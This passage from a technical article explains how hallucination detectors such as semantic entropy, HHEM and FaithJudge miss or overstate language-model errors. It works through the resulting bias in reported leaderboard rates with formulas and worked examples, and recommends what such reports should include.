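All these methods miss an error that the model makes every time. If all ten samples wrongly give 2005 as the year the clinic opened, none contradicts the answer and the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten were correct. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases, which can arise when a model learns a common misconception from its training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error *self-consistent* if 15 samples all meant the same as the model's main answer. On four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Scores below 0.5 are to be expected, because an error with zero entropy ties with correct answers that also have zero entropy and ranks as safer than all other correct answers. If 80 percent of correct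 answers also had zero entropy, the AUROC would be 0.40, since each tie counts as half.

Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make. Tan and colleagues sampled with low randomness, so some of the self-consistent errors might have varied with more.

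Changing the prompt exposes some repeated errors but misses many. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3 begin its answer with a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Between 33 and 48 percent of its wrong answers stayed the same, compared with 83 to 90 percent of its correct ones.

Combining several measures of agreement doesn't solve the problem either, because they all show little disagreement when every sample repeats the same error. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) found that a combination was steadier than individual scores, which varied widely between models and datasets. They calibrate the combination on questions the model answers correctly, which limits false alarms, whereas Sinha's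 procedure limits misses.

A different model is more useful, because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a probe on a second model's hidden states as it processed the first model's answers. Adding a probe on Llama-3.1-70B raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.825 to 0.879. This method requires labelled examples and access to the second model's internals, and it may not help when both models have learned the same misconception.

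## What detector errors do to reported hallucination rates

A model's reported hallucination rate is usually the share of its answers that a detector flags, so it depends on the detector's mistakes as well as the model's. For example, Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a widely used public leaderboard on which language models summarise the same articles. A classifier called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) scores each summary from 0 to 1, and summaries that score below 0.5 are counted as hallucinations.

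HHEM gives each summary a single score, so a summary with one wrong date counts the same as one that is mostly invented. The rate also doesn't separate contradictions from unsupported additions. The leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM, while most published accuracy figures are for a small open version with 110 million parameters.

Vectara's hallucination rate covers only the articles that a model summarises, so refusing hard articles can lower it. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 27 of 900 easy articles and 40 of 100 hard ones. Its rate is 6.7 percent if it summarises them all, but 3 percent if it refuses the hard ones. Vectara therefore also publishes each model's answer rate, and it excluded models that answered less than 95 percent of the time from its launch charts.

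### A new set of articles

The original version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. Their median length was about 217 words, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. By August 2025, the top models had hallucination rates of 0.6 to 1.1 percent, or roughly 6 to 11 flagged summaries each. The 95 percent confidence interval for 6 in 1,000 runs from 0.2 to 1.3 percent, so the leaderboard could barely rank these models.

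In November 2025, Vectara switched to testing models on 7,731 articles from ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex, such as a manual that explains how the pins of an electronic device control its start-up. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 were above 10 percent.

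Rates from the two datasets can't be compared, so a model that went from 1 percent on the old articles to 10 percent on the new ones may not have changed. The new articles are harder, and Vectara changed the prompt, which now forbids inference and limits a summary to 20 percent of the article's length. That limit allows 40 words for a 200-word article but 4,000 for a 20,000-word one. A longer summary gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and may give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. HHEM's own accuracy may also differ between short news stories and long manuals.

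The larger dataset reduces random error. With about 7,700 summaries, a reported rate of 3.3 percent has a margin of error of only 0.4 points either way. But if HHEM systematically misses certain errors, it will miss them in a larger sample too.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Let π be the true share of hallucinated answers, r the detector's recall and f its false positive rate. The detector flags a share r of the hallucinated answers and a share f of the faithful ones, so the reported rate q is

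q = rπ + f(1 − π)

A detector with 80 percent recall and a 10 percent false positive rate overstates the hallucination rate of a model that hallucinates in 50 of 1,000 answers. It catches 40 of the 50 but wrongly flags 95 of the 950 faithful answers, so the reported rate is 135 in 1,000, or 13.5 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent.

| True rate | Hallucinations caught per 1,000 answers | False alarms per 1,000 answers | Reported rate |
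|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 11.4% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 13.5% |
| 33.3% | 267 | 67 | 33.3% |
| 60% | 480 | 40 | 52.0% |

The model with a true rate of 5 percent hallucinates 2.5 times as often as the one with 2 percent, but its reported rate is only 1.2 times as high. This detector overstates any true rate below a third and understates any rate above it. For any detector, false positives and misses cancel when the true rate π equals f/(1 − r + f).

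The formula also gives an upper bound on HHEM's false positive rate. If a detector's recall is at least as high as its false positive rate, the reported hallucination rate can't be lower than the false positive rate. HHEM therefore wrongly flagged at most about 3.3 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's faithful summaries. For the top model on the old leaderboard, the bound was 0.6 percent. With so few false positives, the main risk is that HHEM misses hallucinations, which makes the reported rate too low. At 50 percent recall and no false positives, a reported rate of 0.6 percent would mean a true rate of 1.2 percent.

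### Recovering the true rate

Solving the equation for π gives a correction:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

For a reported rate of 13.5 percent, this gives (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true rate. For 11.4 percent, it gives 0.02.

The correction requires accurate values of r and f. Suppose a developer estimates f from 100 faithful summaries, of which the detector flags 10. The 95 percent confidence interval for f runs from about 5 to 18 percent. The corrected rate is 11.3 percent if f is 5 percent, but it is negative, which is impossible, if f is 18 percent.

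Using a detector to estimate a true hallucination rate of 5 percent to within one percentage point would take roughly 6,400 labelled faithful summaries, even if the detector's recall were known exactly. Without a detector, people would need to label only about 1,800 randomly sampled summaries from the model. Calibrating a detector saves work only if the same recall r and false-positive rate f can be used for many models.

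That is often a poor assumption. Hobbs and Hinson found that some detectors wrongly reject heavily reworded text, so a model that paraphrases more may trigger more false alarms. Another model may make subtler errors that the detector tends to miss. The three models below are invented, and the last column applies the correction with r = 80 percent and f = 10 percent to all of them.

| Model | True rate | Recall | False positive rate | Reported rate | "Corrected" rate |
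|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays close to the source's wording | 5% | 80% | 10% | 13.5% | 5.0% |
| Paraphrases heavily | 2% | 80% | 20% | 21.2% | 16.0% |
| Makes subtle errors | 10% | 40% | 10% | 13.0% | 4.3% |

The models with the most and the fewest hallucinations have now swapped places in the reported ranking. The correction can't fix this because it applies the same formula to every reported rate, which keeps the rates in the same order.

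Detector errors also affect real comparisons. If HHEM's false positive rate for Gemini 3 Pro were also at most 3.3 percent, a reported 13.6 percent would mean a true rate of at least 10.7 percent, and the gap between the two Gemini models would be real. If HHEM raises more false alarms on Gemini 3 Pro's writing style, part of the gap comes from the detector. Vectara's launch post doesn't give HHEM's recall or false positive rate for individual models.

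### Human labels on the hardest summaries

FaithBench provides some of the missing evidence. Bao and colleagues took articles from the old leaderboard and ran five detectors on ten models' summaries of each. They kept articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Some of these articles had been written to trick a model, for example by mixing facts about two people in the same profession. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the final 750 summaries of 75 articles.

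Even the specialists found this difficult. When they first labeled the cases independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0 (1 means perfect agreement). After they discussed the cases, alpha reached 0.749 for clearly consistent and clearly unwanted content. Including the "benign" and "questionable" labels lowered it to between 0.58 and 0.68, depending on how these labels were grouped.

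In the published 2025 version, whose figures differ slightly from the 2024 preprint's, GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unwanted hallucinations, at 40 percent, or 30 of 75 summaries. The rate is high partly because the articles were chosen to be hard. But the old leaderboard had only about 1,000 articles, so if the annotators were right, GPT-4o's true rate there would be about 3 percent even if all its other summaries were faithful. The leading models' reported rates were 0.6 to 1.1 percent. Those models may have been better than GPT-4o, but the comparison suggests that HHEM missed many errors.

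On FaithBench, HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of 55.3 percent and its open version had 52.0, both close to guessing. The best detector, which used GPT-4o to check a summary claim by claim, reached 62.3. Nine of the 13 detectors made more than 70 percent of their mistakes by passing unwanted hallucinations as consistent.

These numbers are unsuitable for correcting an ordinary leaderboard rate because Bao and colleagues used the open version of HHEM as one of the five detectors for choosing the hard cases. Tamber and colleagues also tested detectors on three other collections. The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy in judging whole summaries.

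| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

HHEM did best on AggreFact, whose summaries come from systems older than ChatGPT, even though HHEM was trained on part of RAGTruth. A recall figure from one collection may therefore not hold for another. Newer models' errors may be harder for HHEM to detect, but this result doesn't prove it because the collections differ in other ways too.

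### Why Vectara added an LLM judge

Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reported that the classifier detected hallucinations better than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. In tests such as those in the table above, newer language models could do better than HHEM, but they also struggled on FaithBench. Tamber and colleagues, several of them from Vectara, responded with FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge examples from human annotators.

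To assess a summary, FaithJudge prompts its judge with other models' summaries of the same article. Each comes with the passages that annotators marked as hallucinated, their labels and the related parts of the source. If several models wrongly wrote that a clinic opened in 2005 and annotators marked the error, the judge can look for the same mistake in the new summary.

o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0 percent on FaithBench when given nine annotated summaries as examples, compared with 68.8 percent without them. With the examples, it caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations (81 percent) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent summaries (13 percent). These figures exclude the benign and questionable cases. When Tamber and colleagues counted those as hallucinations, balanced accuracy was 77.6 percent.

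With 81 percent recall and a 13 percent false positive rate, FaithJudge understates true hallucination rates above about 42 percent and overstates lower ones. Tamber and colleagues found that it flagged too few summaries in a FaithBench test where two-thirds of the summaries were hallucinated. With the same error rates, it would report a true rate of 5 percent as 16.7 percent. Its false positive rate may well be lower on easier articles, so the 16.7 percent figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

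FaithJudge's ranking of the ten FaithBench models was also closer to the human ranking than the HHEM leaderboard's was. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the wrong order and the leaderboard put 16. A random ranking would get half the pairs wrong on average. The leaderboard's count is not very stable, however. The rankings Bao and colleagues published, which used a stricter rule for combining annotators' labels, differ from the leaderboard in the order of only five pairs.

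FaithJudge's errors vary by model. For Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, it flagged fewer summaries than the annotators had labelled unwanted. A single correction for all ten models would therefore leave the reported hallucination rates of these three too low.

The reported hallucination rate also depends on which model acts as the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three language models use FaithJudge's method to judge the same 511 responses from each of three models. The table converts their counts into rates.

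| Model being measured | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

The hallucination rate for o3-mini more than tripled between the most lenient judge and the strictest, for the same responses. The ranking of models was steadier, since all three judges, one of which was Llama 4 Maverick, ranked Llama 4 Maverick last.

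FaithJudge needs human annotations for every article, so it can't simply replace HHEM. Its leaderboard uses 72 articles from FaithBench and 439 sources from RAGTruth. Tamber and colleagues removed any RAGTruth source on which no model had hallucinated. The FaithJudge leaderboard also counts invalid responses as hallucinations, while the HHEM leaderboard excludes refusals. The two leaderboards' percentages therefore measure different things. Vectara kept HHEM for the 7,731 articles and runs FaithJudge as a separate leaderboard.

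### Labels made by a similarity threshold

A detector's measured recall and false positive rate are only as accurate as the labels used to compute them. Human labels are expensive, so some studies create labels with a formula. In *HIDE and Seek*, Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) tested HIDE, a detector that measures how strongly a model's hidden states for the question and the answer depend on each other. They counted an answer as correct if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the known correct answer was above 0.9.

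Such a rule can accept a negated answer, since a negation can have a cosine of 0.94 with the original, as in Cao's polar bear example. If the known answer is "The clinic opened in 2015" and a model replies "The clinic did not open in 2015", the rule may label the reply correct. If a detector rightly flags the reply, the flag then counts as a false positive, while a miss counts as correct. The rule can also label a correct answer wrong when it is much longer than the known one and its cosine falls below 0.9.

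We don't know how often this happened in the HIDE experiments. Many known answers in their datasets are short names or phrases, so wrong names are probably more common than negations. The encoder, nli-roberta-large, was also trained on NLI data, which may help it separate contradictions.

Chatterjee and colleagues also used two other rules. One required an exact match, which rejects wrong dates but also rejects correct paraphrases. The other accepted answers with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. Under that rule, "The clinic opened in 2005" would count as correct with a score of 0.8. It shares four of its five words with the known answer, in the same order. The negated sentence would also pass, with a score of 0.67.

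HIDE's average AUROC on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 73.6 percent with the cosine labels and 73.4 percent with the ROUGE-L labels. The similar scores are weak evidence that either set of labels is right, because both rules can mark the same wrong answers as correct.

Random labelling errors pull a detector's AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a share a of the answers labelled hallucinated are really correct, and a share b of those labelled correct are really hallucinated. If these mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

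measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − a − b)

With a and b both at 10 percent, a perfect detector would score only 0.90.

Labeling mistakes that are related to a detector's scores can make the detector look better than it is. In the extreme case, a detector flags answers with low cosine similarity to the known answer, and the labels come from the same cosine. Its AUROC is then 1.00 by construction, even if it accepts every negated answer. The HIDE results may show a milder form of this problem. One baseline, lexical similarity, measures how many words a model's repeated answers share, typically with ROUGE-L. Switching from cosine labels to ROUGE-L labels raised lexical similarity's average AUROC by 1.4 to 2.8 points for all six models, while HIDE's changed by less than 0.4 points. Some other baselines also gained on the two Gemma models, so the shared formula may not fully explain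 the increase.

A reported hallucination rate can be circular if the same detector is used to filter the answers and to measure the rate. Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers, 5 percent of them hallucinated, and removes those flagged by a detector with 80 percent recall and a 10 percent false positive rate. This leaves 865 answers, including 10 hallucinations, for a true rate of 1.2 percent. The rate measured with the same detector is zero because every answer it flags has already been removed.

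### What a reported rate should include

A percentage alone doesn't tell a reader what the detector counted. A usable report should also give:

- **The reference.** Without it, readers can't tell whether the rate measures faithfulness or something closer to factuality.
- **The unit of checking.** If each of 100 answers has ten claims and ten answers contain one false claim each, the rate is 10 percent of answers but 1 percent of claims. The unit also affects accuracy. HHEM-2.1-Open had a balanced accuracy of 52.6 percent on FaithBench when it judged whole summaries and 66.7 percent when it judged claims separately.
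- **The scoring rule and threshold.** These include the detector's version, how it combines scores and how the report treats refusals.
- **Separate rates for contradicted and unsupported content.** Readers can then apply their own definition of hallucination.
- **A human-labelled sample from the model being measured.** Recall and false positive rates from another model's answers may not apply.

The sample can include both flagged and unflagged answers. Suppose a detector flags 135 of a model's 1,000 answers. People read 100 of the flagged answers and find 30 real hallucinations, then read 100 of the other 865 and find one. The estimated true rate is

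0.135 × 0.30 + 0.865 × 0.01 = 0.049

or 4.9 percent. This calculation doesn't borrow a recall or false positive rate from another model.

The estimate is still rough, mainly because of the unflagged answers. Only one hallucination was found in the 100 unflagged answers checked, but their true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.4 percent, which would raise the overall estimate to almost 9 percent. Reviewers should therefore read mostly answers that the detector passed, even though nearly all of them will be faithful.
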